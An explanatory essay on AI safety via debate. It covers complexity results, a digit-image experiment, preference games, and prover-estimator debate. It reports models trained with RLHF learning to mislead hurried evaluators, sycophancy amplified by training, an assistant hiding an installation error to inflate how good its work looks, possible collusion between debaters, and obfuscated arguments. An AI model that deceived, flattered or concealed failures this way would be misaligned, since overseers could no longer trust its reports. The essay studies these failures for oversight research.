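Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with a computer procedure, H, to see how far debate could extend what a judge can decide. H reads a question q and the players' statements, then returns yes or no. It must run in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, such as its square or cube. The players, Alice and Bob, have unlimited computing power. Alice tries to get a yes and Bob tries to get a no.

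Computer scientists sort problems into complexity classes by the resources needed to solve them. As far as anyone knows, each extra turn of debate lets the same kind of judge decide problems in a higher class.

| What happens before the verdict | When the correct answer is yes | Complexity class |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | H(q) returns yes | P |
| Alice gives x | Some x makes H(q, x) return yes | NP |
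| Alice gives x and Bob replies with y | Some x makes H(q, x, y) return yes for every y | Σ₂P ("sigma-2") |
| Alice and Bob keep alternating, for longer on longer questions | Alice has a winning reply to everything Bob might say | PSPACE |

P contains the questions that the judge can answer alone, such as whether 15 is prime. NP contains those where the judge can check a solution but may need someone else to find it. For example, a huge Sudoku may take far too long to solve, but a completed grid is quick to check. Irving and colleagues compare NP to ordinary reinforcement learning, where the judge only has to recognise a good answer.

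Some questions need a reply as well. Suppose a railway wants a timetable that keeps every town connected no matter which tenth of its trains break down. Alice proposes a timetable. The judge can't try every combination of breakdowns because there are too many. But if the timetable has a weakness, Bob can name a combination that cuts off a town, and the judge can check that one case. Finding such a timetable is a problem in Σ₂P.

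PSPACE contains every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of turns is in this class. So is counting the primes up to a very large number, since a computer can test the numbers one by one, remembering only the current number and the count so far. Irving and colleagues proved that for any problem in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge with which optimal debate play leads to the right answer. Almost all experts believe that PSPACE is far larger than NP, though nobody has proved that it is even larger than P.

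The judge may not have to read much of the debate either. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) analyse a game in which Alice writes out an entire calculation and Bob points to one wrong step. For a calculation of s simple logical operations, the judge reads log₂ s bits to learn which step Bob is pointing to, then three more for that operation's two inputs and its output. With 1,048,576 operations, the total is 23 bits. They also prove that for any problem that an efficient debate can decide, the number of bits the judge must read grows only with the logarithm of the question's length.

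These theorems assume that both players play perfectly and that the judge, though limited, never makes a mistake. The theorem about PSPACE also assumes that the designer can choose a judge to suit the problem, whereas a human judge already has habits and blind spots. Irving and colleagues call the results analogies and do not expect practical machine learning to solve everything in PSPACE. They infer from the theory that the judge's own ability to solve a problem needn't limit what a model can learn to solve.

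Some questions will be too hard for any debate of reasonable length. Irving and colleagues propose that the judge should reward a player for admitting this, as long as the player can defend the admission. Without that condition, a player could safely give the same answer to every question. In a debate about who can win a game of Go, Alice could say that 100 moves won't settle it. The two players would then play, with Bob trying to win quickly and Alice trying to delay. If Bob won within 100 moves, he would have shown that the question could be settled.

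### A first test with handwritten digits

Language models in 2018 were too weak to argue in ordinary language, so Irving and colleagues tested the idea on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. Their judge was a small neural network that saw only a few pixels of each image. They trained it to recognise digits from randomly chosen pixels, then froze it. With six random pixels, it classified the digit correctly 59.4% of the time.

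In the debate, both players saw the whole image. One argued for the true digit and the other for a false one. They took turns revealing pixels until the judge had seen six, three from each player. Neither could lie about a pixel, but the liar could choose misleading ones. In one example, the image showed a 5 and the liar claimed it was a 6. The liar revealed pixels along the curve at the bottom, which made it look like a 6. The honest player then revealed pixels in the top right corner, where most 6s have none.

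The debates used two sets of rules. With precommitment, the liar named a false digit at the start, and the judge decided which of the two claimed digits fitted the pixels better. Without it, the judge chose among all ten digits, and the liar won if the judge chose any wrong one. The percentages below show how often the judge chose the right digit.

| Pixels revealed | Random pixels, no debate | Debate without precommitment | Debate with precommitment |
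|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

The rise from 59.4% to 88.9% is the best-known result, but the two figures are not quite comparable. The judge chose among ten digits in the first case and between two in the second, so random guessing would be right 10% of the time in one and 50% in the other. On the other hand, the debateüle was scored strictly against the honest player, because the experimenters played a separate game for each of the nine possible lies and counted the image as a win for the liar if any lie worked. The 74.4% result is easier to interpret because the judge still chose among ten digits. Debate raised accuracy by 15 percentage points in that test, even though an opponent picked half of the pixels to mislead the judge.

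Without precommitment, the liar could see which pixels the honest player revealed and then aim for whichever wrong digit fitted them best. Going second was also an advantage. With six pixels and no precommitment, the honest player won 81.5% of games when the liar started and 67.4% when the honest player did. With precommitment, the order mattered less, and the honest player won 90.4% and 87.4% respectively. If the order matters in a debate between language models, developers could have both players speak at once, play each debate twice with the order reversed, or give one side a few points in advance, as Go players do.

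The lies that succeeded were mostly claims that the digit was an 8 or a 9. Irving and colleagues think this was probably because the rules let players reveal only pixels that contained ink. The best evidence against an 8 is often a blank space where an 8 would have a line, and the honest player could not show it. Debate can favour the truth only if the format lets the honest player present the evidence for it.

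A search program, not a trained model, played the debaters in this experiment. It had full access to the judge and simulated 10,000 continuations before choosing each pixel. The results are therefore good evidence of what happens when both debaters play almost optimally against this judge, but they don't show that training would produce such play. The debaters' advantage was also in seeing more than the judge, whereas debate is meant to supervise models that can reason better than the judge.

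### Debates over two answers and over one

In the 2018 game, each player chooses an answer. Experimenters often assign the answers instead, as in the MNIST test. This guarantees a disagreement and makes the result easy to score, but it forces one player to defend a false answer, which the original game did not require.

A debate can also be about a single answer, which a proposer gives and a critic responds to. In the prime-counting debate, for example, Alice gives a count and Bob only challenges hers. In the experiments of Kenton and colleagues, the proposer writes a solution to a mathematics problem, the critic writes a critique of it, and the judge reads both. In a longer version, the proposer can reply before the verdict. Both players can also think in text that neither the judge nor the other player sees. One model learns both roles, and in the shorter version each role gets about half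 of each training batch.

As in Kenton and colleagues' RLAIF training, the proposer's reward is the share of the judge's votes in its favour, and the critic's reward is the rest. The critic therefore gets more reward for showing the judge why a wrong solution is wrong, but when the solution is right, it can increase its reward only by talking the judge out of the correct verdict. Kenton and colleagues tried telling the critic to confirm correct solutions and criticise only flaws that matter, and also tried telling it to make the strongest case against every solution, with the same reward rule both times. In the 2018 game, by contrast, a player who thinks the rival is right can give the same answer and still have a chance of winning.

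Elasky and colleagues let the critic agree with the proposer, and both can win or both can lose. The critic then has no need to attack a correct answer. But the game is no longer constant-sum. If developers used these outcomes as rewards in training, both players could win by agreeing on a wrong answer that the judge accepts, which is the kind of collusion Irving and colleagues wanted to rule out. Elasky and colleagues did not train their debaters, so they did not test whether this would happen.

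The judge's task also differs between the two forms. With two answers, the judge decides which player did better, so one of them wins even if both answers are wrong. If there is only one answer, the judge can reject it, but she has no second answer to compare it with and relies on the critic to raise any objection she hasn't thought of.

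## What each game does with a judge's mistake

Irving and colleagues explain debate with the question "Where should I go on vacation?" Alice answers "Alaska" and Bob answers "Bali". If the judge picks a winner at this point, the two have played a preference game. This is enough to find the best destination, even one the judge wouldn't have thought of, if she can correctly rank any two destinations. Whenever Alice names a destination that isn't the best, Bob can win by naming a better one, so Alice's only safe answer is the best one.

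Suppose the judge prefers Bali because it sounds warmer, but has forgotten that she needs a new passport. Debate, unlike a preference game, lets Alice point out that the passport won't arrive in time, and the judge switches to Alaska. Bob can then reply that an expedited passport takes only two weeks, and the judge switches back to Bali. The debate ends when one player no longer expects to change the judge's mind and resigns.

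If Alice switches to Hawaii, which is warm and needs no passport, Bob should still win under the rules Irving and colleagues propose, because Bali was a good enough reply to Alaska. If the judge really would rank Hawaii first, Alice should learn over many rounds to open with it. A preference game would teach her the same thing. The two games lead to different results when the judge ranks a pair wrongly and someone could explain the mistake to the judge.

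### A false answer can be the only equilibrium

A strict Condorcet winner is always the only equilibrium of a preference game without a KL penalty, and the proof takes a few lines. Call this answer c. For a given prompt, P(c ≻ y) is greater than 1/2 for every other answer y. If a policy π sometimes gives a different answer, a rival who always submits c beats it more than half the time:

$$P(c \succ \pi) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\pi(c) + \sum_{y \neq c} \pi(y)\,P(c \succ y) > \tfrac{1}{2}$$

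Any other answer beats c less than half the time, so either player can secure at least 1/2 by always submitting c. Since the payoffs add up to 1, both players must get exactly 1/2 at any equilibrium. If one of them ever gave a different answer, the other could get more than 1/2 by always submitting c. So both always submit c at equilibrium, and neither can gain by switching to another answer.

If c is false, a better training algorithm would only reach the false answer sooner. Going back to a reward model wouldn't help either. When the judge's preferences fit the Bradley-Terry formula, the highest-scoring answer beats every other answer more than half the time, so maximising the score and playing the preference game lead to the same answer.

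When the judge's preferences form a cycle, the policy gives any one false answer only some of the time. In the earlier example with three answers that beat each other in a circle, the equilibrium policy gives each one a third of the time. If only one of the three is true, the policy is wrong two-thirds of the time.

### Ten rounds with a mistaken judge

Take a prompt with one true answer, T, and one false answer, F, and suppose the judge prefers F with probability 0.7. The numbers here are illustrative. If the policy gives F with probability p, the win rate of F is 0.5p + 0.7(1 − p) and the win rate of T is 0.3p + 0.5(1 − p). F's win rate is therefore 0.2 higher whatever p is. With Wu and colleagues' update rule and a step size of 1, the odds of F against T grow by a factor of e^0.2, about 1.22, every round. If the odds start even, they reach e², about 7.4 to 1, after ten rounds, and the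 policy gives F 88% of the time.

Now suppose the players can object and reply before the verdict, and as a result the judge prefers F with probability only 0.2. Real debate training would also update how the players argue, but keeping the same update rule for the answers isolates the effect of the changed verdict. The difference in win rates is now −0.3, so the odds of F shrink by a factor of e^0.3 each round.

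| Before the verdict | Probability that the judge prefers F | Odds of F multiplied each round by | F after ten rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody argues | 0.70 | 1.22 | 88% |
| An objection exposes the error in F | 0.20 | 0.74 | 5% |
| Spurious objections to T mostly cancel the sound one | 0.55 | 1.05 | 62% |

In the last row, training still selects F, only more slowly. To change that, the arguments must bring the average probability below one half, but they don't have to succeed in every debate. If a sound objection lowers the probability from 0.7 to 0.2 whenever a debater raises it, the average falls below 0.5 once the objection appears in more than 40% of debates.

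The objections can also come late. If the model needs five rounds to learn how to find the flaw, F will have risen to 73% by then. Four more rounds bring it back below 50%, and ten bring it down to 12%.

Debate can also make the result worse. Suppose the judge would prefer T with probability 0.6 without a debate. The preference game would reduce F from 50% to 27% in ten rounds. If clever but spurious objections to T lower that probability to 0.4, debate would instead raise F to 73%.

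A KL penalty limits the damage in the preference game but doesn't correct the judge. If the reference model gives T 90% of the time and F 10% of the time, the judge prefers F with probability 0.7, and τ is 0.1, then the equilibrium policy gives F about 45% of the time. Without the penalty, it would always give F.

*Challenging the Evaluator* (2025) tested how readily language models give up an answer when they meet a counterargument. Every model gave up correct answers less often than incorrect ones, whatever the type of rebuttal, and debate needs AI judges to have this asymmetry. But rebuttals with more reasoning were more persuasive whether or not the reasoning was right. The asymmetry therefore helps only if it holds against opponents trained to write detailed, convincing objections to true answers.

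### What an objection needs

You can check three features of any such game: whether a player sees the rival's answer before speaking, whether the judge reads the player's objection to it, and whether the rival can reply. Alice relied on the first two when she brought up the passport, and Bob needed the third to mention the expedited service.

A player who can't see the rival's answer can still rebut mistakes in advance. Alice could write "Alaska, because your passport won't arrive in time for a trip abroad", which argues against Bali without naming it. If the judge prefers this version to both Bali and plain "Alaska", it is the Condorcet winner, and the preference game will lead to it. Since the players are copies of one model, they might well learn which mistakes their rivals tend to make. Rebutting mistakes in advance gets harder as the number of plausible ones grows. An answer that guards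 against fifty of them will be long, while a debater only has to discuss the one that the rival made.

Showing the objection to the judge matters because the reward depends on her verdict. If a model privately criticises and revises its draft, the answer may well improve, but a judge who sees only the finished answers is no better at spotting the errors that remain.

The right to reply protects true answers from bad objections. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) reports an experiment in which people took a quiz for a reward while a persuader argued for a given answer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was more persuasive than humans who had an incentive to succeed. Quiz-takers became more accurate when it argued for correct answers and less accurate when it argued for wrong ones. A critic can sway a judge in the same way when nobody can reply.

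| Game | Player sees the rival's answer first | Judge reads the objection | Accused can reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPPO | No | No | No |
| Debate about one answer, short version in Kenton and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No |
| Debate about one answer, longer version in Kenton and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Debate in the 2018 proposal | Yes | Yes | Yes |

These differences also suggest, by analogy, that a preference game belongs at Σ₂P, the complexity class that corresponds to one statement and one reply. An answer wins if the judge prefers it to every possible rival answer, and "there is an answer such that, for every rival answer, the judge says yes" has the same form as a problem in Σ₂P. Irving and colleagues don't classify preference games this way, and the analogy is drawn from their definitions, not a theorem.

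Even that probably overstates how well the preference game does. In the earlier railway example, Bob replied to Alice's timetable with a set of breakdowns that would cut off a town. In a preference game, he would have to submit his own timetable without seeing hers. His might be better, but it needn't show the judge what is wrong with Alice's. The preference game also ends there, whereas each further turn of debate moves the problem up the ladder.

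### What preference games do better

A rival answer can expose a fault without any argument, for example when only one of two summaries of a contract mentions the fee for cancelling early. The probability of 0.7 in the worked example already includes whatever the judge learns by comparing the answers. For many errors, comparison alone may bring that probability below 0.5, and then the preference game selects the truth without a longer transcript.

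Competition may also reduce undue trust. *Confirmation bias* (2025) warns that human evaluators who think an AI system knows more than they do are more likely to defer to it when they shouldn't. If two copies of the same system disagree, a judge can't defer to both, though she may still defer to whichever sounds more confident. This applies equally to preference games and debate.

Preference games are also better suited to disagreement between judges. Debate protocols usually assume that the judge can settle the last disputed point correctly. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that some of these points will themselves be hard matters of judgement, such as how much weight an experiment should carry in deciding whether a new AI agent is scheming (secretly working against its developers). Experts may disagree about this, and breaking the question into smaller parts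 helps only if people can judge the parts more reliably than the whole.

A preference game doesn't need a single right answer. Munos and colleagues define the preference function as the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers one answer to another. The game therefore includes disagreement between people by definition, and its equilibrium can mix several answers.

With only two answers, though, the equilibrium is majority rule. If 60% of travellers prefer Bali, both players always submit Bali, so the travellers who prefer Alaska never get it.

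The preference function also doesn't show why people disagree. If 30% of raters choose T because they spotted an error in F, the other 70% outvote them just as they would outvote people with unusual tastes. In debate, a player can tell the majority what the minority noticed. But if raters differ only in taste, there is no error to point out, and debate may only reward the more eloquent player. The better game for a task therefore depends a lot on whether raters disagree because of their values or because some of them missed facts.

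The strongest point in favour of preference games may be that they don't train any model to attack correct answers. A player in a preference game gets more reward by improving its own answer, unlike a critic who faces a correct solution in a constant-sum debate. If both players know the truth, they compete to state it well. However, the answer only has to seem better to the judge, so a model can also learn to make its errors more convincing.

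### A test of training against hurried evaluators

The experiment by Wen and colleagues described earlier is relevant to this risk, although it used ordinary RLHF and tested neither game. Its reading task came from QuALITY, a set of questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). The model chose between two answers and argued for its choice. One reward model learned from people's verdicts on such arguments, and another from votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' outputs.

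In a pilot study on programming, evaluators usually wrote two or three simple tests for each program. Wen and colleagues therefore rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests in the dataset. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with human verdicts, compared with 0.49 for true correctness and 0.63 between two human evaluators.

The evaluators were 35 experienced readers and 10 students with Python experience. For each task, they judged answers to 250 questions that the model had answered both before and after training. They didn't know which version had written each answer, and they earned more for correct verdicts. The last column below covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

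| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Evaluators' verdicts that were wrong | Wrong answers that evaluators accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, verdicts on arguments | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

With the first reward model, the evaluators did worse than chance. They used the full three minutes on the reading questions both before and after the model was trained, and spent slightly longer on the programs afterwards, so they weren't putting in less effort. The trained model's arguments contradicted themselves less often, and its programs were harder to read. One of its wrong programs passed every test an evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set, compared with 58.3% for the untrained model's program.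 When Wen and colleagues used true correctness as the reward instead, the model became more accurate, and its wrong answers misled people far less often.

Serious problems with the set-up weaken this as evidence that training finds a judge's weaknesses. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that neither reward model for the reading task received the passage. The model in training received less than 500 tokens of it. According to GPT-4o, between 86% and 88% of the shortened passages didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The model therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, and the reward model couldn't have identified a correct answer anyway, so the model could learn little except how to sound convincing.

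Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the Chatbot Arena reward. They gave both models the full passage, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and they saw no reward hacking. When they shortened the passages again and hid them from the reward model, accuracy stayed close to chance, but the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy didn't return. Switching models or adding reasoning must therefore account for part of the difference.

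They repeated only one of the three set-ups and didn't rerun the human study. In the programming task, the prompt exceeded the model's input limit in about a third of cases, but they didn't retrain that model with a higher limit. They also accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and think this has already happened in products trained on users' reactions.

Wen and colleagues replied in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, a version of the critique posted on the forum LessWrong. They said they had hidden the passage from the reward model on purpose, because people with little time can't check long texts either. They also pointed out that popular training software often shortens inputs.

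I would treat the figures in the table as evidence about a judge who can't check the facts, not as an estimate of what RLHF usually does.

Debate might not have fixed this experiment, because a second copy of the model would have seen the same shortened passage and usually couldn't have known which answer was wrong either. An objection can correct the judge only if at least one player knows something she doesn't.

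### Biased judges and judges who see only part of the work

The theory of biased judges is on firmer ground. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, examine sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's beliefs even when they are false. They assume that RLHF multiplies the probability of each answer by exp(βr) and then rescales, where r is its reward and β is the strength of the optimisation. If a share p of the original model's answers agree with the user's false belief, training changes that share by

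$$\frac{p\,(1-p)\,(m_1 - m_0)}{Z}$$

Here m₁ is the average of exp(βr) over the answers that agree, m₀ is the average over those that don't, and Z is the average over all of them. The share rises exactly when m₁ is larger than m₀.

Shapira and colleagues don't discuss preference games, but their formula applies to each round of the game because SPPO's update has the same form, with the win rate as the reward and η in place of β. In the first round of the worked example, m₁ is e^0.6 and m₀ is e^0.4, which gives a rise from 50% to 55%.

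A model that rarely makes the mistake at first changes slowly, because p(1 − p) is small. If F started at 1% instead of 50%, it would take 23 rounds to reach 50%. The formula also shows that a judge can be right about an error on average and still reinforce it. When β is large, a few flawed answers with extremely high rewards can make m₁ larger than m₀ even if most flawed answers score badly. Careful testing on typical answers could easily miss this.

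Their remedy is to subtract a penalty for agreement from the reward, just large enough to stop sycophancy from rising. A developer can do this only for a bias she already knows about and can measure. A critic rewarded for any error the judge accepts as real could also find errors nobody had listed.

Other mistakes come from missing information. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, consider a judge who sees only part of what the model did and has to guess the rest. In their main example, an assistant tries to install software, fails, and can hide the error message. Suppose, for illustration, that a working installation is worth 1 and a failed one 0, and that a judge who sees no error message thinks there is an 80% chance that the installation worked. She then values a hidden failure at 0.8 and an openly reported one at 0. By the Bradley-Terry formula, she prefers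 the hidden failure 69% of the time, although the two are equally bad.

Lang and colleagues prove that RLHF with such a judge maximises how good the work looks to her. If the resulting policy isn't truly the best one, it must show deceptive inflation (making its work look better than it is), overjustification (giving up some real value to make a good impression), or both. For example, an assistant that fills the screen with needlessly detailed logs shows overjustification.

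A preference game with this judge has the same problem. She compares outputs by how good they look, so an output that looks better than all the others is the Condorcet winner.

Lang and colleagues also examine a fix that involves no second player. If developers know what the judge believes about the parts she can't see, they can sometimes infer her values from her choices. But sometimes several different sets of values fit her choices equally well, and developers can't distinguish them by collecting more feedback of the same kind.

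In a debate, the rival could tell the judge that the installation failed and that one command discarded the error message. If she believes this, the hidden failure is worth 0 to her, the same as the reported one, and she has no preference between them. To favour the honest report, she would also have to mark the other down for hiding the message. And she needs a reason to believe the rival. Irving and colleagues let players reveal small parts of material that is too large for the judge to read, such as a section of a web page, but the revealed part has to be genuine. They point out that two players can't usefully debate how a coin landed if nobody ever shows the coin. Here, the rival could show her the command. If the assistant had deleted that as well, she would have only the players' conflicting claims to go on.

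## When telling the truth wins a debate, and when it does not

*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, by Vojtěch Kovařík and Ryan Carey, analyses debates in which the players can't lie about facts and can only choose which ones to show the judge. A false answer can still win such a debate.

Their model treats the world as a list of facts. The question has a numerical answer between 0 and 1, which depends on some of those facts. Both players know every fact. Each gives an answer, and they then take turns revealing facts until each has had N turns. The judge starts with a set of expectations about the world, updates them correctly on each new fact and ends with an estimate f̂ of the answer. If the players answered a₁ and a₂, player 1 earns

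$$|\hat f - a_2| - |\hat f - a_1|$$

and player 2 earns the opposite, so the player whose answer is closer to the judge's final estimate wins. Kovařík and Carey leave out lies because a player would lose by telling one that the rival could expose and the judge could check.

A debate with no turns is a comparison of answers, and both players do best by submitting the judge's initial estimate. This gives a baseline for measuring what the arguments add.

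### When the facts don't fit into the debate

For example, a bridge might be safe only if all ten of its parts are sound. The judge thinks each part has an even chance of being sound, so she starts out giving the bridge a 1 in 1,024 chance of being safe. In fact, all ten parts are sound. If Alice has five turns, she can show the judge five of them, which raises the probability to 1 in 32, or about 3%. Bob only has to talk about something else. Both players therefore do best to answer "3%", although the right answer is 100%. With ten turns, Alice could show the judge every part, and the right answer would win.

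Kovařík and Carey prove this in general. If the answer depends on at most N facts, N turns per player are enough, because either player can reveal all of those facts alone. If it depends on even one more, the error can be as large as the 0-to-1 scale allows. In the bridge example, debate is still slightly better than comparing answers, since 3% is closer to the truth than 0.1%.

Bob can do more damage by raising distractions. Suppose he mentions that one of the bridge's suppliers once forged its steel certificates. Alice then has to spend a turn showing that this steel came from elsewhere. If each of his objections takes one turn to make and three to answer, she soon runs out of turns. In Kovařík and Carey's version, the problem and its solution are equally unlikely beforehand, so the judge's initial estimate takes both into account. Once Bob raises the problem, the judge's estimate falls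 to zero until Alice answers it. This failure makes debate worse than comparing answers, because a judge who only compared answers would never hear about the problem without its solution.

Debate works better when each fact is a separate piece of evidence. The judge can then add up the strength of the evidence on each side, measured in log-odds (the logarithm of the probability of yes divided by the probability of no). For example, suppose ten modest studies support a treatment, with a strength of 0.5 each, and two stronger studies count against it, with a strength of 1.5 each. The totals are 5 for the treatment and 3 against, and the difference of 2 corresponds to a probability of 88% in the treatment's favour. Each player presents their strongest evidence first.

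| Turns for each player | Evidence presented for | Evidence presented against | Judge's final estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 12% |
| 6 | 3 | 3 | 50% |
| 10 | 5 | 3 | 88% |

Debate helps here if it is long, but a short debate is worse than none. The judge's error depends on how much evidence each side has not presented, so debate is biased against answers that rest on many small pieces of evidence. If each fact matters at most half as much as the one before, the judge can stop much sooner. Kovařík and Carey prove that in that case, 16 turns per side limit the error to a sixteenth of the range of possible answers, even if each turn reveals only one binary digit of a fact.

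### The advantage of speaking last

In the treatment example, it makes no difference who speaks first, but it can matter a great deal when each new fact reverses the meaning of the earlier ones. Suppose a lamp starts off and has twelve switches, each of which turns it on if it is off and off if it is on. The judge thinks each switch has one chance in a thousand of having been pressed, so she starts with about a 1% probability that the lamp is on. In fact, someone has pressed all twelve, so the lamp is off.

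If a player reveals that someone pressed the first switch, the judge's estimate jumps to 99%. When the other player reveals the second, it drops back to 1%. With three turns each, the last speaker can always leave the estimate at whichever of these two values they want. A random speaking order makes this fair to the players, but every answer from about 1% to 99% then gets the same average reward, so training does not favour the true one. Debate does much worse here than comparing answers, which would have led to 1%, an almost correct answer.

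Kovařík and Carey show that the last speaker's expected reward equals the distance between the two answers when both lie in this range, and that the worst-case error is at least half the width of the range. They suggest testing a debate by reversing the speaking order, and distrusting it if the rewards change a lot. They add that the first speaker may sometimes have the advantage in real debates, because first impressions influence people. However, a debate can pass this test and still give a wrong result. In the bridge debate, the order makes no difference, yet the result is wrong by 97 percentage points.

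The bridge result also depends on a naive judge, who updates on each fact as if someone had picked it at random. A shrewder judge would notice that Bob could have won by showing her a single unsound part, and that he never did. She could conclude that all ten parts are sound after hearing about only a few. Irving and colleagues relied on the same reasoning in the cat-and-dog game, where the judge could trust a claim about a pixel if the opponent left it unchallenged. But Bob's silence is evidence only if he would have found an unsound part if there were one.

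### Flaws that neither player can find

An obfuscated argument takes advantage of this. Both players may know that the argument has a flaw without being able to find it. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, illustrate the problem with prime numbers. If a 600-digit number is the product of two 300-digit primes, both players can use a standard test to learn quickly that it isn't prime, but the test doesn't find the factors. Nobody knows an efficient way to find them, and RSA encryption depends on this being hard.

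Alice claims that the number is prime. She divides the possible factors up to its square root into ten ranges and says that none of them contains a factor. Exactly one of these ten claims is false, and Bob has to challenge one. If he guesses, he has about one chance in ten of being right, and Alice then divides the range he chose into ten smaller ones. After ten challenges, the chance that his range still contains the factor is one in ten billion. In the earlier debate about the number of primes up to 16, Bob won because he could count the primes in each half. Here he is just as honest and knows that Alice is wrong, but he loses because he can't tell which range contains the factor.

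He could say, "I don't know where the mistake is, but there must be one." But a dishonest critic could say the same about a long argument that is correct. In both cases, the judge checks a step or two of a complicated argument and finds nothing wrong. With prime numbers, Bob might convince her that finding factors is much harder than testing whether any exist, so his failure to find one means little. An expert whose doubts come from years of experience may have no such explanation.

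Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described the problem in 2020 after running debates between people about physics questions. Dishonest debaters could often build such arguments in those debates, which suggests that the problem is not limited to cryptography.

How much harm this does depends on the judge. If she accepts any argument that survives the challenges, a false answer backed by 1,000 steps, one of them wrong, wins 999 times out of 1,000 against an opponent who guesses which step to challenge. This is worse than simply comparing the answers, when she might have doubted the false one. If she ignores every long argument that she can't check completely, she falls back on her own opinion of the answers. Debate is then no better than a comparison, and long arguments no longer help the true answers that need them.

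### Writing out the whole argument

Irving and colleagues' result about PSPACE assumes players with unlimited computing power, so it doesn't rule out obfuscated arguments for real players. In 2023, Brown-Cohen and colleagues set a stricter requirement, which they call doubly-efficient debate. The honest player must be able to win with little more computation than it takes to solve the problem, even if the dishonest player has unlimited computing power. The judge's work must also stay small.

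We can think of the task as a procedure with T steps, some of which need a human judgement. The simplest version works like the 2026 game described earlier. Alice writes down every step, Bob points to one he says is wrong, and the judge checks only that step.

An honest player needs about T log T units of computation, and the judge makes a fixed number of human judgements, however large T is. If the judge makes no mistakes, the player defending the truth always wins. The theorem also relies on cross-examination, in which separate copies of a player answer questions without seeing the rest of the debate. The copies can't coordinate their answers, so a liar can't easily adapt the story. Developers can cross-examine a language model by deleting the earlier messages before asking the question.

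People often disagree about a step, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues also designed a version for uncertain judgements. In their example, Alice reviews research on whether caffeine helps students learn, and wants to exclude a study because it has a clear flaw. She must state what fraction of people would agree about the flaw, say three quarters. If Bob disputes this, human raters vote, and Alice wins if the result is close enough to three quarters. If he doesn't, the players draw the step's outcome at random with that probability. Each supplies a random number and the sum determines the outcome, so Alice can't choose it.

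In this version, the side with the right answer wins at least 60% of the time. A developer could run 101 independent debates and take the majority verdict, which would be right about 98% of the time. The theorem holds only if small errors in the human judgements have a limited effect on the final answer. If changing every judgement's probability by at most ε changes the final probability by no more than Kε, the number of judgements grows with K² and doesn't depend on T. However, with K = 1, the published protocol needs about 20 million judgements to settle one disputed step. That figure comes from the constants in a proof, and a practical version would presumably need far fewer judgements.

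Obfuscation fails here because Alice has to write everything down. To defend her claim about the 600-digit number, she would have to show that each possible factor doesn't divide it, which is impossible in practice. The same rule can defeat an honest player. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that a calculation that is short for an AI model can be far too long to write out in a form people can judge. In a debate about software, Alice would have to document how and why every piece of the code works before Bob asked his first question. If nobody can write out the full argument, this kind of debate can't take place, and the judge must decide from the answers alone.

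### Asking the critic for probabilities

Prover-estimator debate goes back to exploring one branch of an argument but no longer asks Bob to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into parts. Bob, the estimator, only says how likely each part is to be true. A debate with several levels works like this:

1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question, and Bob gives a probability that the answer is yes. Alice earns a small reward if a random draw with this probability matches her answer.
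2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right. She also splits the claim into a few subclaims that would settle it.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how likely they are to be true or false together.
4. A random draw from these probabilities marks each subclaim true or false, and the rules of the argument determine whether the main claim would then be true. Alice earns reward if this shows that Bob's earlier probability was wrong in the direction she named, and loses reward if it was wrong in the other direction.
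5. Alice picks one subclaim, and the players repeat steps 2 to 4 with it.
6. At the last level, human judgement decides whether the claim is true, and this verdict replaces the random draw.

The game is zero-sum. With k levels still to go, Alice's reward is

$$r_k = \rho^{-k}\,a_k\,(m_k - \hat p_k)$$

Here p̂ₖ is Bob's probability for the current claim, and mₖ is 1 if the claim comes out true and 0 otherwise. The number aₖ is 1 if Alice said "too low", −1 if she said "too high", and 0 if she said "about right". Each level counts ρ (rho) times as much as the level above it.

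Suppose Alice claims that a program works because all ten of its functions work. One function has a bug, and neither player knows which. If Bob had to name the faulty function, he would fail nine times out of ten. Here he can instead counter Alice's obfuscated argument by being honest about his uncertainty: he says that the program doesn't work, that exactly one function is faulty, and that each has a 90% chance of being fine. These probabilities are consistent, so Alice gains nothing by comparing them. She then picks a function and says that 90% is too low. Nine times out of ten the function works and she gains 0.1, and once in ten it doesn't and she loses 0.9, so on average she gains nothing.

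Suppose all ten functions work, but Bob dishonestly says that the program has only a 20% chance of working. To be consistent, he can give each function an 8% chance of being the only faulty one. His error about the program is 0.8, but his error about any one function is only 0.08. The rewards therefore grow from level to level. If the lower level counts ten times as much, Alice can win back 0.8 by picking any function and showing that it works.

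### Arguments that survive small errors

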